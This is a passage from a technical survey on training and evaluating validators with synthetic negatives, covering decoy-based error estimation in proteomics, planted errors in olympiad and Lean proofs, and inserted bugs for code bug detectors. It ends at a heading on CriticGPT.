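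*Semi-supervised learning for peptide identification from shotgun proteomics datasets* (Käll, Canterbury and colleagues, 2007) introduced Percolator, which learns a better score by using decoys as training negatives. Positives are harder to find, because so many target matches are wrong. Percolator starts with a small set of high-scoring targets as positives and trains a classifier to separate them from the decoys. The classifier computes a weighted sum of features such as the raw score, the charge and the peptide's length. Percolator then rescores all the matches, selects the targets that now look reliable, and repeats the process.

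In an experiment with the usual enzyme, trypsin, Percolator identified 17% more spectra than a method that needed fully labelled training data. With other enzymes, it identified up to 77% more. Spivak and colleagues explain that earlier classifiers often did poorly when the instrument or conditions changed, and that collecting new labelled examples was expensive. Decoys are easy to generate, so Percolator can retrain for each experiment. But its error estimates also come from decoys, so the extra identifications are a real gain only if training has not distorted those estimates.

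### Keeping training decoys out of the estimate

If Percolator trains on the same decoys it later counts, it may learn accidental features of individual decoys and push five of the nine below the threshold. The wrong target matches stay above the threshold because Percolator was not trained on them as negatives. The estimate falls to (4 + 1)/1,000, or 0.5%, although the list is no more accurate. A program set to a 1% target would then lower its threshold and accept more wrong matches.

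Granholm and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 100 simulated datasets. Each had 2,500 target and 2,500 decoy matches, described by 50 random features. To represent correct matches, they raised one feature of 1,000 targets by ten standard deviations, which made those targets very easy to find. At an FDR of 1%, an ideal program would accept about 1,010 targets. When Percolator trained and tested on the same matches, it accepted too many targets, and its error estimates were wrong. Its results were close to the ideal when it trained and tested on separate matches.

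Early versions of Percolator used two sets of decoys, one for training and one for estimating error. Wrong target matches still took part in training, sometimes as positives, but the second set of decoys did not, so it no longer fairly represented the wrong targets. Percolator's developers replaced this design with three-fold cross-validation. The program divides the spectra into three parts, trains on two and scores the third, then rotates until it has scored all three.

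Information can leak even between separate training and test parts, because a single peptide often produces several spectra. If some are in the training parts and others in the test part, the classifier is scoring a peptide it has already seen. In their 2024 reanalysis, Freestone and colleagues looked for this problem in nine runs of a mixture of 18 known proteins, adding sequences from outside the mixture to the database to recognise false matches. Percolator's estimated error was consistently above the limit, for limits from 1% to 10%. When they analysed each run separately, which leaves fewer repeated peptides, the excess shrank greatly.

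PeptideProphet, another popular rescoring program, did worse. With the error limit set at 1%, its error reached 2.72% in the worst case, or 9.95% with the default filter of Philosopher, the software that runs it. Repeated peptides cannot fully explain this, because PeptideProphet doesn't use cross-validation and its error rose when the runs were separate.

The same three researchers then developed RESET, which they describe in *A semi-supervised framework for diverse multiple hypothesis testing scenarios* (2024). After targets and decoys compete, RESET randomly assigns about half of the winning decoys to training. It labels the rest as targets, so the classifier cannot use labels to distinguish them from wrong target matches during training. It then throws away the training decoys, reveals which "targets" are really decoys, and uses those hidden decoys to estimate the error.

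Under the equal-chance assumption, half of all wrong matches land on targets, a quarter on training decoys and a quarter on hidden decoys. Each hidden decoy therefore represents two wrong targets:

estimated FDR = 2 × (hidden decoys + 1) / targets

With 1,000 targets, four hidden decoys now give an estimated FDR of 1%. *How to Train a Postprocessor for Tandem Mass Spectrometry Proteomics Database Search* (Freestone, Käll and colleagues, 2025) combined RESET with Percolator. The new version kept the FDR within its limit and typically found slightly fewer peptides than the original, but slightly more when it used two decoys per target.

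Developers should likewise never measure the error of a validator on the synthetic negatives used to tune it. Holding some back is not enough by itself, because held-out decoys come from the same recipe as the training decoys, and a classifier can still use any feature that all decoys share as a source shortcut. Granholm and colleagues mention one such feature, the number of spectra that match the same peptide, which differs slightly between decoys and wrong targets. Spivak and colleagues removed three of Percolator's original 20 features because they relied on protein-level information, which makes it hard to validate a method with decoys. As with FREA's reaction classifier, good results on held-out synthetic negatives may not carry over to natural ones.

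### Entrapment

To check a program's error estimates independently, researchers need false matches that the program cannot distinguish from ordinary target matches. In an entrapment experiment, they add sequences that should be absent from the sample, and the program processes these as ordinary targets with their own decoys. The added sequences may be taken from another species or made by shuffling. The researchers then count how many of the program's reported discoveries are entrapment sequences.

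Converting that count into an error rate is easy to get wrong. Let *N*ₜ be the number of original targets on the list, *N*ₑ the number of entrapment sequences on it, and *r* the ratio of entrapment to original sequences in the database. Wen and colleagues distinguish a lower bound on the share of false discoveries from an estimated upper bound, which they call the combined estimate:

lower bound = *N*ₑ / (*N*ₜ + *N*ₑ)

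combined estimate = *N*ₑ(1 + 1/*r*) / (*N*ₜ + *N*ₑ)

Suppose *r* is 1 and a list contains 990 original targets and 10 entrapment sequences. The lower bound is 1%, because it counts only the 10 known errors. The combined estimate is 2%, because it also allows for 10 wrong matches expected among the original targets. A lower bound above the program's limit is evidence that the program fails, but the lower bound can't show that the program succeeds.

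Wen and colleagues reviewed 17 earlier entrapment studies and judged only three to be valid evidence that a program controlled its error. Six used the lower bound, though two of these added at least five entrapment sequences per original, which makes the bounds nearly equal. Eight used another formula, (*N*ₑ/*r*)/*N*ₜ, which usually underestimates the error but can also overestimate it.

The combined estimate is often too high, because many of the original peptides really are in the sample and so can't be false discoveries. Wen and colleagues therefore introduced a paired estimate, which gives each original peptide a shuffled partner. An entrapment discovery counts as:

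- one error if its original partner scored higher;
- two if the partner missed the threshold;
- three if the partner passed with a lower score.

When both sequences in a pair are wrong, each is equally likely to score higher, so the counts of one and three average to two, the correct number. When the original is right, it usually scores higher, so the count is usually one. If four of the 10 entrapment sequences in the example had higher-scoring partners and the other six had partners below the threshold, the total would be 16 errors, or 1.6%.

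To test the estimates, Wen and colleagues used the 18-protein mixture again and added 636 castor bean peptides for every peptide from the mixture. Any castor match had to be false, so they could count errors directly. Both the combined and the paired estimates, averaged over 100 sets of shuffled sequences, agreed closely with the direct count.

### Results of the 2025 assessment

Mass spectrometers collect data in two main ways. In data-dependent acquisition, the instrument selects peptides of one mass at a time and breaks them up. In data-independent acquisition (DIA), it breaks up everything within a wider range of masses, so each spectrum mixes fragments from many peptides and is harder to interpret.

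Wen and colleagues tested four search engines (Tide, Sage, MS-GF+ and MSFragger) on 24 data-dependent runs from a human cell line. For all four, the paired estimates were close to the engines' reported error rates. The DIA programs did much worse. The table gives the results at a reported FDR of 1%. A program passed if the upper bound was within its limit and failed if the lower bound exceeded that limit. Other results were inconclusive.

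| Program | Datasets | Peptide level | Protein level | Highest protein-level bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN | 10 | 1 pass, 8 inconclusive, 1 fail | 3 inconclusive, 7 fail | 2.0–3.5% |
| Spectronaut | 10 | 9 inconclusive, 1 fail | 10 fail | 3.0–5.6% |
| EncyclopeDIA | 4 | 1 pass, 3 inconclusive | 4 fail | 6.7–9.1% |

Both peptide-level failures occurred on single-cell data, where the bounds were 2.3% to 4.7% for DIA-NN and 3.8% to 7.6% for Spectronaut. Such errors also make a program look more sensitive than it is. On the single-cell data, DIA-NN reported up to 48.3% more peptides at its nominal 1% than it would have at a paired estimate of 1%. This would give it an advantage if programs were compared by number of discoveries.

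Developers have started to report both kinds of figure. *ProjDIA*, a 2026 method for analysing DIA data, lists the observed share of entrapment sequences separately from the combined estimate.

### When a filter removes the false sequences

Entrapment can fail if the program discards the added sequences before the final search. This happens in two-step searches, which researchers use when a database is very large. The first search finds proteins that seem to be present, and the second covers only those. Yi and Fu (2026), in *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control*, studied searches that keep a protein only if at least two different peptides support it.

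A real protein can easily pass that filter, and all its peptides then enter the second search, including ones the instrument never measured, which can receive wrong matches. An entrapment protein can pass only if it collects two wrong matches by chance, so few remain to reveal errors in the second search. The filter removes most decoys for the same reason, so the program's own error estimate is also too low.

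Yi and Fu tie each entrapment sequence to its original and keep or drop the two together. They tested this on 100 simulated datasets with known correct answers. When the program filtered targets and decoys separately, ordinary entrapment estimated that the program's error was within its limit, but the true error was above it. The estimate from tied entrapment matched the true error. Tying decoys to targets in the same way brought the program's error back to its limit.

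They then searched two sets of human gut samples against 9.9 million bacterial sequences. With tied decoys, the two-step search found 25.7% more peptides than a single search in one set and 52.1% more in the other. The estimated error stayed close to the 1% limit with tied decoys but exceeded it with separate filtering.

### Near-identical peptides

Some of the most convincing wrong matches are to peptides that closely resemble the right one. The amino acids leucine and isoleucine, for example, have the same mass, so two peptides that differ only in having one in place of the other can have almost indistinguishable spectra. Related proteins also contain many peptides that differ by one or two amino acids. If the right peptide is missing from the database, a near-identical one may get a very high score. A shuffled decoy shares far fewer fragments with the right peptide and will rarely score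 as well.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that shuffled sequences cannot account for such errors. If the 1,000 accepted targets included six false matches to near-identical sequences and nine random ones, there would still be about nine decoys, so the estimated error rate would stay at 1% while the true rate was 1.5%. Entrapment with shuffled sequences would miss the same six.

Other researchers had objected that testing shuffled decoys with shuffled entrapment sequences is circular. Wen and colleagues reply that they based their failing verdicts mostly on the lower bound, which requires only that the entrapment sequences be absent from the sample. Near-identical mistakes would add to the errors this bound misses, so the DIA failures remain valid. The passes are less certain because the upper bounds rely on their own equal-chance assumption.

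Using sequences from another species doesn't solve this problem. Wen and colleagues got similar results with thale cress, a plant, but its proteins are so different from human ones that they too offer few near-identical peptides. A species more closely related to humans would offer more, but nobody has established how close it should be. Wen and colleagues also found that the human cell line may have been contaminated with material from species that researchers might use for entrapment, in which case some supposed negatives would be valid matches.

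A more direct approach is to look for natural errors. In their 2024 reanalysis of the cell-line data, Freestone and colleagues compared an ordinary search with a wider one that allowed for chemical changes. They counted a peptide from the ordinary search as dubious if the wider search reassigned its spectrum to another peptide and accepted that peptide at an FDR of 1%. Across the 24 runs, 0.26% to 0.66% of the accepted peptides were dubious. These figures are below the 1% limit, but they include only errors for which the wider search found a convincing alternative.

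## Mathematical proofs: planted errors and false alarms

Unlike a shuffled peptide, which is almost certainly not in the sample, an altered proof may still be valid. A reader can often fill in a deleted step, and an argument can still hold with a wrong constant. Anyone who plants an error therefore has to judge how serious it is, and expert markers don't always agree about that.

Markers at the major mathematics olympiads give partial credit, awarding each solution 0 to 7 points under a scheme that divides the points among the steps of the proof. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses these schemes to plant errors of a chosen size.

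### Errors planted to a target grade

Their method, TROJAN, starts from a problem, its marking scheme and a correct reference solution, and runs in a loop:

1. The developer sets a target: the number of points the new solution should earn on each line of the marking scheme.
2. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes a solution to match. It may copy the reference closely where the target is full marks. Elsewhere it has to make a mistake that a competent student might make, in proportion to the points lost.
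3. The same model, with a different prompt, grades the solution line by line and compares the result with the target.
4. Where the two differ, the model makes the error larger or smaller and changes as little else as possible.
5. The loop stops once the self-critique has accepted the solution twice in a row, or after five rounds.

The target grade then serves as the label. The prompt includes a worked example from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The problem is to prove that every digit of *n*ᵏ in base 2*n* is greater than a given number *d* once the odd number *n* is large enough. The reference solution proves this for the lowest *k* digits and remarks that there are no others, because *n*ᵏ is smaller than (2*n*)ᵏ. The planted error omits that remark, which lowers the grade from seven points to six. Many readers would fill in the missing step without noticing, so whether a solution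 like this counts as a negative depends on the developer's cutoff.

Ospanov and colleagues checked the labels by having two experts grade a sample of 50 synthetic solutions. The target and expert grades matched exactly in 67% of cases and were within one point in 83%. Cohen's kappa between them, with each disagreement weighted by the square of its size, was 0.78.

The labels agreed with expert grades about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but some labels were further off than ordinary differences between markers can explain. The experts' kappa with each other was also 0.78, and they gave the same grade only 51% of the time. However, they never differed by more than one point, whereas 17% of the targets were at least two points off and 10% at least three. One possible cause is that the critic is the same model as the generator. Even with the reference solution, it may overlook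 an accidental mistake in a passage that was supposed to earn full marks. More rounds of self-critique did not obviously help. In a trial with ten solutions per setting, kappa with expert grades was 0.88 when the loop could run for five rounds and 0.68 when it could run for seven, though ten solutions are too few to establish a real drop.

### Errors planted by people

Ospanov and colleagues also planted errors by hand in the reference solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems, and two annotators graded the resulting 48 solutions. The language models under test had an average kappa 0.07 lower on these than on 48 synthetic solutions from the same competition. A developer who tested only on the synthetic set would therefore slightly overestimate a validator's performance.

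Both sets contain planted errors, so comparing them doesn't show how either compares with natural errors. People chose the errors in the hand-made set just as deliberately. Logical gaps were the most common, at 35%, partly because they are easy to control.

In both sets, a solution made by damaging the reference still mentions most of the steps in the marking scheme. Kimi-K2.5 graded one solution that the annotators had given 0 points. Without the reference and marking scheme, it awarded an average of 0.69 out of 7 points over 16 attempts. With them, it awarded all 7 points every time. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that weaker models give credit for the expected steps without considering whether an early mistake has undermined the later ones. A model's own failed proof may not follow the reference at all, so natural errors may mislead graders in this way less often.

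### Fine-tuning on planted errors

The complete synthetic set has 200 solutions to problems from four competitions. Ospanov and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters on it. The table gives kappa before and after fine-tuning. "With reference" means the model also had the marking scheme.

| Test set | Model | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025, also in training | 9B | 0.02 → 0.35 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
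| USAMO 2025, also in training | 27B | 0.36 → 0.47 | −0.11 → 0.06 |
| USAMO 2025, not in training | 9B | 0.02 → 0.23 | 0.06 → 0.08 |
| ProofBench | 9B | 0.70 → 0.79 | 0.47 → 0.53 |
| ProofBench | 27B | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.49 → 0.48 |

The first two rows show the paper's main fine-tuning result. The paper does not name the test set for them, but it is almost certainly drawn from USAMO 2025, because the untuned 9B model's scores are identical to those in a later experiment that tests only on that competition. The accompanying text mentions agreement with human grading, which suggests that the scores are for the 48 hand-made solutions.

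If so, the test is easier than it looks, because the training data include synthetic solutions to problems from the same competition. When Ospanov and colleagues removed those from training, the 9B model's gain with a reference fell from 0.33 to 0.21. (Another table in the paper is supposed to exclude USAMO 2025 as well but repeats the 0.35, so 0.23 is the safer figure.) Without a reference, as is usual in research, neither model did much better than chance.

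ProofBench tests transfer to natural errors. It consists of competition proofs that language models wrote as genuine attempts, graded by a separate group of experts. The 9B model improved with and without a reference, and Ospanov and colleagues conclude that TROJAN's errors generalise to real mistakes. The 27B model's kappa barely changed.

The 27B model's typical error did shrink, from 1.81 points to 1.44 with a reference, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Kappa compares two quantities:

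kappa = 1 − (mean squared difference between the grades) / (mean squared difference if the same grades were paired at random)

The numerator fell by 37%. Since kappa hardly moved, the denominator must have fallen by about a third. The experts' grades did not change and the model's average grade moved only slightly, so the model's grades must have become less spread out. A model that avoids extreme grades makes fewer large mistakes whether or not it finds more errors. The paper also reports no TNR or FNR, so it does not show how many more invalid proofs a validator built on these grades would reject.

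### Errors that a proof checker confirms

Lean can label proofs written in it as correct or incorrect by itself. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) pairs 250 correct Lean proofs with incorrect attempts at the same theorems. Here, a learned validator is meant to give partial credit to failed attempts that got most of the way, so that a model learning to write proofs can learn from them.

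Claude Opus 4.5 produced the incorrect versions in five ways, with 50 pairs for each. The table shows how often two models picked the correct proof. A model had to pick it in both orders of presentation, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. CompassJudger-14B is a model trained to compare answers.

| Incorrect version | Claude Opus 4.5 | CompassJudger-14B |
|---|---|---|
| One small change to a correct proof | 46% | 28% |
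| A failed proof with comments defending it | 52% | 34% |
| Python code instead of a Lean proof | 72% | 100% |
| Mistakes typical of language models | 50% | 12% |
| A long, elaborate, wrong proof | 60% | 2% |

Lean had to parse each incorrect proof and then reject it, and a further filter removed proofs with superficial faults. Python code is exempt because it isn't Lean, and the paper is unclear about whether the long proofs were checked. Where the check applies, the purity of the negatives is practically certain, which no expert audit of TROJAN could achieve.

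However, it doesn't make the errors realistic. CompassJudger only had to recognise the programming language to get a perfect score on Python, and its overall score of 35.2% is above chance because of that one category. Claude's scores are difficult to compare with the others because Claude wrote the incorrect versions. Familiarity might help it find the errors, or it might rate its own writing more highly. Ospanov and colleagues left their generator out of their tests to avoid this kind of bias. Ulusan and colleagues did not train anything on their pairs and leave open whether a better benchmark score would lead to better training.

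### False alarms as negatives

A validator that reads a whole proof has to search for errors and judge them at the same time. Nie and colleagues separate the two tasks in a system called OSVerify. One model, the proposer, looks for possible errors in the complete proof, then focuses on each half and each quarter in turn. A validator then considers one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is a false alarm, a minor error, or an error serious enough to invalidate the proof.

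The validator votes 16 times on each proposed error. A proof's score is the highest share of "serious" votes that any of its proposed errors receives:

score(proof) = max over proposed errors *e* of (share of votes that call *e* serious)

The system rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold, so one convincing false alarm is enough to reject a valid proof. On one of the test sets, the proposer raised 672 errors in 200 proofs, an average of about 3.4 per proof. If a valid proof attracted three false alarms and the validator wrongly confirmed each with an independent probability of 2%, the system would reject the proof about 6% of the time, above a 5% limit on FNR.

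That is why Nie and colleagues train the validator on false alarms. Each candidate is a proposed error, labeled positive if it does invalidate the proof and negative if it is a false alarm. These negatives are semi-natural because the proposer was looking for real errors, but the developers deliberately gave it valid proofs, which had none.

The labels come from two rules:

- Every error proposed on a valid proof is a negative.
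- An error proposed on an invalid proof is a positive if an untrained copy of the validator, with the reference solution in view, calls it serious in at least three of five votes. Otherwise Nie and colleagues discard it.

The rule for valid proofs is reliable only if the proofs are actually valid. Nie and colleagues re-examined one of their test sets, Hard2Verify (H2V), and relabeled five of its 42 "valid" proofs as invalid, although mathematicians had checked every step. One of the five claims that when a rectangle is divided into smaller rectangles, every cut must run all the way across. A rectangle with an undivided top half and a bottom half cut in two is a counterexample. If a proof like this were in the training data, a correct objection to it would be labeled a "false alarm". Most of the training negatives come from Putnam competition problems, whose official solutions are probably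 more reliable than model-written proofs.

Nie and colleagues also removed examples that the untrained validator got right in all five attempts. That left 1,687 training examples, 903 negative and 784 positive.

### Results on natural errors

The test proofs contain natural errors, and experts gave or confirmed the labels. The table shows TNR for whole proofs at an FNR of at most 5%. All three result columns use the same underlying model, gpt-oss-120b. In "whole-proof voting", the model judged each complete proof 16 times.

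| Test set | Invalid / valid proofs | Whole-proof voting | OSVerify, untrained | OSVerify, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 58 / 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| H2V | 163 / 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 59 / 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Splitting the task helped on every set, and it helped more than training did. Training made a large difference only on Putnam100. If 5% of candidates were valid, training would reduce the reviews per valid proof kept from 6.9 to 3.1 at the Putnam100 rates, but only from 9.4 to 8.5 at the rates for FirstProof-Eval, a set of research-level problems.

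Training on false alarms also improved TNR under a stricter limit, an FNR of zero, which means that no valid proof is rejected. Before training, at least one false alarm on a valid Putnam100 proof received every vote, so any threshold that accepted all the valid proofs rejected nothing, and TNR was 0%. After training, TNR at the same limit was 85.8%.

However, Putnam100 is also the set where a proof's origin reveals whether it is valid. Its valid proofs are official solutions written by people, while its invalid ones were written by three language models. Training drew on the same collection, which supplied 774 of the 903 negatives. The validator could have improved partly by learning to dismiss objections to anything that reads like an official solution. Training did not help on H2V, where language models wrote every proof.

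Nie and colleagues have a different explanation for H2V. The untrained validator already confirmed nearly every invalid proof in which the proposer had found something, and a better validator can't confirm errors that the proposer never raises. The two explanations are compatible, and a test on valid and invalid Putnam proofs from the same authors would help distinguish them. FirstProof-Eval mixes human and machine authors, but its gain of 4.3 points is only two or three of 59 invalid proofs, and a 5% limit on false rejections allows only one among its 35 valid proofs. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the test proofs, which tends to inflate the results for every method in the table.

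### What the labelling rule throws away

Some of the reported errors that fail to get three votes are real but weren't recognised by the voting model, like the misapplied theorems in the earlier example. Others are false alarms on invalid proofs. Discarding them means that every negative in training comes from a valid proof and every positive from an invalid one. The validator could therefore get every training example right by judging the proof and ignoring the objection, without ever having to tell a false alarm from a real error in the same proof.

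One of Nie and colleagues' experiments suggests that this possibility is worth taking seriously. They trained another validator without the vote, counting every error proposed on an invalid proof as a positive, so the label depended only on whether the proof was valid. This version reached a TNR of 84.8% on Putnam100, three quarters of the full gain, and 60.0% on FirstProof-Eval, about half of the full gain. The vote is useful, but the validator can learn a good deal without labels showing which objections are correct.

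Rejecting an invalid proof for the wrong reason may do little harm in a filter, since the decision is still right, but an author who wants to correct the proof needs the right reason. Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger commercial models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI, and it found mistakes in all of them that human experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. This is good evidence that OSVerify can find natural errors in research, but without a count of false alarms, it doesn't show how often an author would have to read a wrong objection.

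### Repaired proofs as positives

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, were short of positive labels rather than negative ones. They collected about 2,000 expert labels on proofs that language models had written for university-level problems. To make good use of the experts' time, they selected proofs on which repeated runs of a model disagreed. Many of those proofs contained errors, so most of the labels were negative. Training on these labels made the validator too strict.

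Kong and colleagues therefore made synthetic positives. They asked the models that had written the proofs to revise them, using the correction the experts had suggested for each error. Strong models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then checked the revised proofs, and about 1,200 passed and joined the training data as positives. The table shows the validator's results at each stage on 94 held-out expert-labelled proofs.

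| Stage | TNR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.6% | 23.9% |
| Trained on expert verdicts and reasons | 72.1% | 33.9% |
| More expert-labelled, error-prone proofs added | 79.8% | 43.2% |
| Repaired proofs added | 77.0% | 18.6% |
| Proof accepted only if all eight runs accept it | 85.0% | 20.6% |

The repaired proofs more than halved the FNR but lowered the TNR by 2.8 points. They have an advantage over official solutions as positives because each has the same author and much the same style as the broken proof, so the validator has less opportunity to learn from differences other than the error.

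The weakness of the repaired proofs is the way they were checked for remaining errors. On Kong and colleagues' benchmark of 888 expert-labelled proofs, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 27% and 29% of the invalid ones. If some repaired proofs still contain errors that these models miss, training on them will train the validator to miss the same errors. The small fall in TNR could reflect this, or it could just be the usual effect of greater leniency. The test may also be somewhat easy, because the held-out proofs, though new, may be for problems the validator saw in training.

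Kong and colleagues also checked whether models that rejected an invalid proof had found the right error. Counting only rejections with an adequate explanation lowered the average TNR of 11 models by 12.3 points. Even models with no special training as validators therefore often reject invalid proofs for the wrong reasons.

In their classification of errors, only 2% of GPT-5.5's failures when writing proofs were structural, such as an incomplete argument. When it judged other models' proofs, structural errors accounted for 22% of the invalid ones it accepted. A developer who collected GPT-5.5's failed proofs as negatives would therefore have few structural errors to tune a validator with, and the validator might miss such errors.

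### Model votes with a human audit

Experts can also check a method of producing proofs instead of every proof. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four language models generate proofs in several ways. The models wrote some from scratch, rephrased reference solutions, and filled in key steps that the researchers had hidden. The researchers did not ask for errors in most of these proofs, but the models made many. Filling in hidden steps produced particularly subtle errors, such as an unjustified transition in an otherwise sound proof.

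Three models then made a total of five judgments on each proof, and Yang and colleagues kept only the proofs with a unanimous verdict. They grouped these proofs by problem source, method and generating model, and had people check a sample from each group. The required agreement with the human verdicts rose from 75% in the first round to 90% in the third, and any group that failed a round was dropped. Of 30 groups, 18 passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%. The audit took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 for labelling every proof by hand.

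Unanimous verdicts from several models were evidently not enough by themselves, since 12 groups failed. The 94.3% figure is slightly inflated because it comes from the same checks that decided which groups to keep. It covers valid and invalid proofs together, so the purity of the negatives alone could be higher or lower.

Yang and colleagues trained validators of three sizes on about 20,900 proofs and tested them on 238 others, each labelled by two people. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 71.9% to 79.0% for the 14-billion model and from 72.5% to 82.4% for the 32-billion model. The test set includes proofs on which the labelling models disagreed, which the unanimity rule had kept out of training. Two of the three labelling models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 74.6% and 74.5% on the test set, below all three trained validators. Agreement among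 several models, with the worst groups removed, evidently provides better labels than one of those models would alone.

The smallest validator's accuracy also rose on two sets of model-written proofs labelled by other teams' experts, from 70.8% to 75.7% on the Open Proof Corpus and from 59.3% to 67.5% on ProofBench. This is some of the clearest evidence of transfer in mathematics, though the training errors were mostly semi-natural instead of planted. However, accuracy counts both valid and invalid proofs, and 141 of the 238 test proofs are valid, so part of the gain could come from accepting more valid proofs instead of rejecting more invalid ones.

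## Program code: inserted bugs and bugs found in use

A developer can run a program, so labels for code are easier to check than labels for proofs written in ordinary language. The developer seeds a bug by changing working code and labels the result as buggy. Buggy code is a negative here, although many papers on bug detection call it a positive.

### One function, three changes

This Python function returns the first word of a text:

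```python
def first_word(text):
    i = text.find(" ")
    if i == -1:
        return text
    return text[:i]
```

The second line looks for the position of the first space. If there is none, `find` returns −1 and the function returns the whole text.

| Change | Edit | Result for "hello" | Label "buggy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | `return text` becomes `return i` | −1 | Right |
| Chosen to be hard to spot | `i == -1` becomes `i < -1` | "hell" | Right |
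| Harmless | `i == -1` becomes `i <= -1` | "hello" | Wrong |

The random change returns a number where the caller expects a word, which most reviewers would notice. The second change makes a condition always false, so a one-word text loses its last letter, but a normal sentence still gives the right answer. The third change has no effect, because `find` never returns anything below −1.

A test with a one-word text would distinguish the second change from the third. If the tests contain only longer texts, both versions pass, and a developer who discards every version that passes loses the hard bug along with the false label. The original code can also contain bugs, and *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a benchmark of inserted security flaws, counts it as a false alarm when a model finds one.

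### BugLab: learning to insert bugs

*Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) introduced BugLab, which trains two models against each other. A selector inserts a bug by changing a variable, an operator or a constant, or by swapping two arguments of a function. A detector must then find and repair the bug, or answer that there is none. The two models are trained in turn, the detector on the selector's bugs and the selector to produce the bugs that the detector handled worst.

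The table shows how often the detector gave the correct location and repair. In one test set, about one function in ten is unaltered and the rest have randomly inserted bugs. The other contains 2,374 real bugs from the histories of Python packages.

| Training bugs | Inserted bugs | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Random, fixed set | 69.4% with fresh insertions, 62.4% without | 21.2% with fresh insertions, 20.0% without |
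| Learned selector | 69.6% | 24.2% |
| Learned selector, plus harmless rewrites of the code | 70.3% | 26.4% |

The selector added 3.0 points on real bugs but only 0.2 on inserted bugs, so a developer who tested only on inserted bugs would conclude that it was hardly worth training. A second model design gave similar gains, 3.4 points on real bugs and 0.1 on inserted bugs.

Part of the gain came from the detector reporting bugs more readily. On the repaired versions of the real bugs, the detector trained with random insertion still reported a bug 52.5% of the time, and the one trained with the selector did so 67.1% of the time. But the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all thresholds, also rose from 0.108 to 0.160, so the selector did improve the ranking.

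It did so without making the mix of bug types more realistic. Swapped arguments made up 11.9% of the real bugs, 8.4% of the random ones and 23.8% of the selector's. About 19% of the random bugs would have to change type to match the real mix, compared with 24% of the selector's. Allamanis and colleagues describe the selector's bugs as hard to find but not necessarily realistic. Difficulty within each type evidently matters too, which a comparison of types alone would miss.

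Rewarding difficulty also encourages false labels, because a detector can't find a bug in a harmless change. The trained detector often suggested replacing `x.find(y) <= -1` with `x.find(y) == -1`, the harmless change from the table above. Allamanis and colleagues attribute this to the selector, which had inserted such changes as bugs. Of the 1,000 warnings they inspected on popular packages, only 19 were real bugs. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a later system that rewards a bug-inserting agent for difficulty but penalises valid bugs with extreme solve rates, which discourages both trivial bugs and bugs that are nearly impossible to fix.

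### Training for rare bugs

He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, separated two reasons why learned bug detectors fail in practice. They trained a detector of wrongly used variables on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with inserted bugs. It was nearly perfect on a test set made the same way. When they replaced the inserted bugs in the test set with real ones, its true negative rate fell by 56%. When they also added a realistic amount of correct code, its precision, the share of its warnings that are real bugs, dropped to 3%.

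The second drop occurs because buggy functions are much rarer than correct ones. He and colleagues' main test set for this type of bug has 336 buggy functions and 61,539 correct ones. A detector trained only on synthetic bugs caught 119 of the 336 and wrongly flagged about 5.4% of the correct functions (its FNR). That is roughly 3,350 false warnings, so its precision was 3.4%. If half of all functions were buggy, its precision would be about 87%. He and colleagues cite an estimate of one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones, and at that ratio its precision would be about 0.3%. Here a person reads the candidates that the validator rejects rather than those it accepts, so the workload depends mainly on FNR.

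The remedy was to train in two phases. The first used about 150,000 synthetic bugs of each type and as many correct functions. The second used only 626 real wrong-variable bugs and 872 real wrong-operator bugs, among tens of thousands of correct functions. The table compares this method with other ways of using the same data.

| Training | Wrong variable: precision / TNR | Wrong operator: precision / TNR |
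|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 3.4% / 35.4% | 9.7% / 49.1% |
| Real only | No warnings | 47.7% / 25.9% |
| Both mixed in one phase | 5.7% / 24.1% | 13.0% / 41.6% |
| Synthetic, then synthetic bugs made rare | 35.6% / 6.3% | 26.9% / 5.9% |
| Synthetic, then real | 64.8% / 13.7% | 52.3% / 44.0% |

The fourth row is the most informative control because bugs are as rare in its second phase as in the full method's, but they are synthetic instead of real. Rarity alone made the detector cautious, while replacing the synthetic bugs with real ones made it both more precise and better at catching errors. Mixing everything together wasted the real bugs, because the synthetic ones outnumbered them by more than 170 to one.

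For wrong variables, the full method caught only 46 of the 336 bugs, far fewer than training on synthetic bugs alone did, but it cut false warnings from about 3,350 to 25. For wrong operators, its TNR was only about five points lower.

He et al. also tried BugLab's bugs in the first phase, using an older model design. For wrong operators, the final TNR was 32.2%, compared with 11.8% after random insertion, and precision was slightly higher. For wrong variables, neither version caught more than four bugs. Learned insertion can therefore prepare a model better for real examples, but not for every type of bug.

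He and colleagues ran the full method on current open-source code and inspected 100 warnings of each type. Of the wrong-variable warnings, 50 were real bugs. Only 6 of the wrong-operator warnings were bugs, and 80 were code quality issues, such as an unconventional way of comparing a value with `None`. The detector had learned to flag these issues from its "real bugs", which were extracted automatically from developers' past edits, so natural negatives can also include examples that aren't errors.

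### CriticGPT: bugs inserted by people

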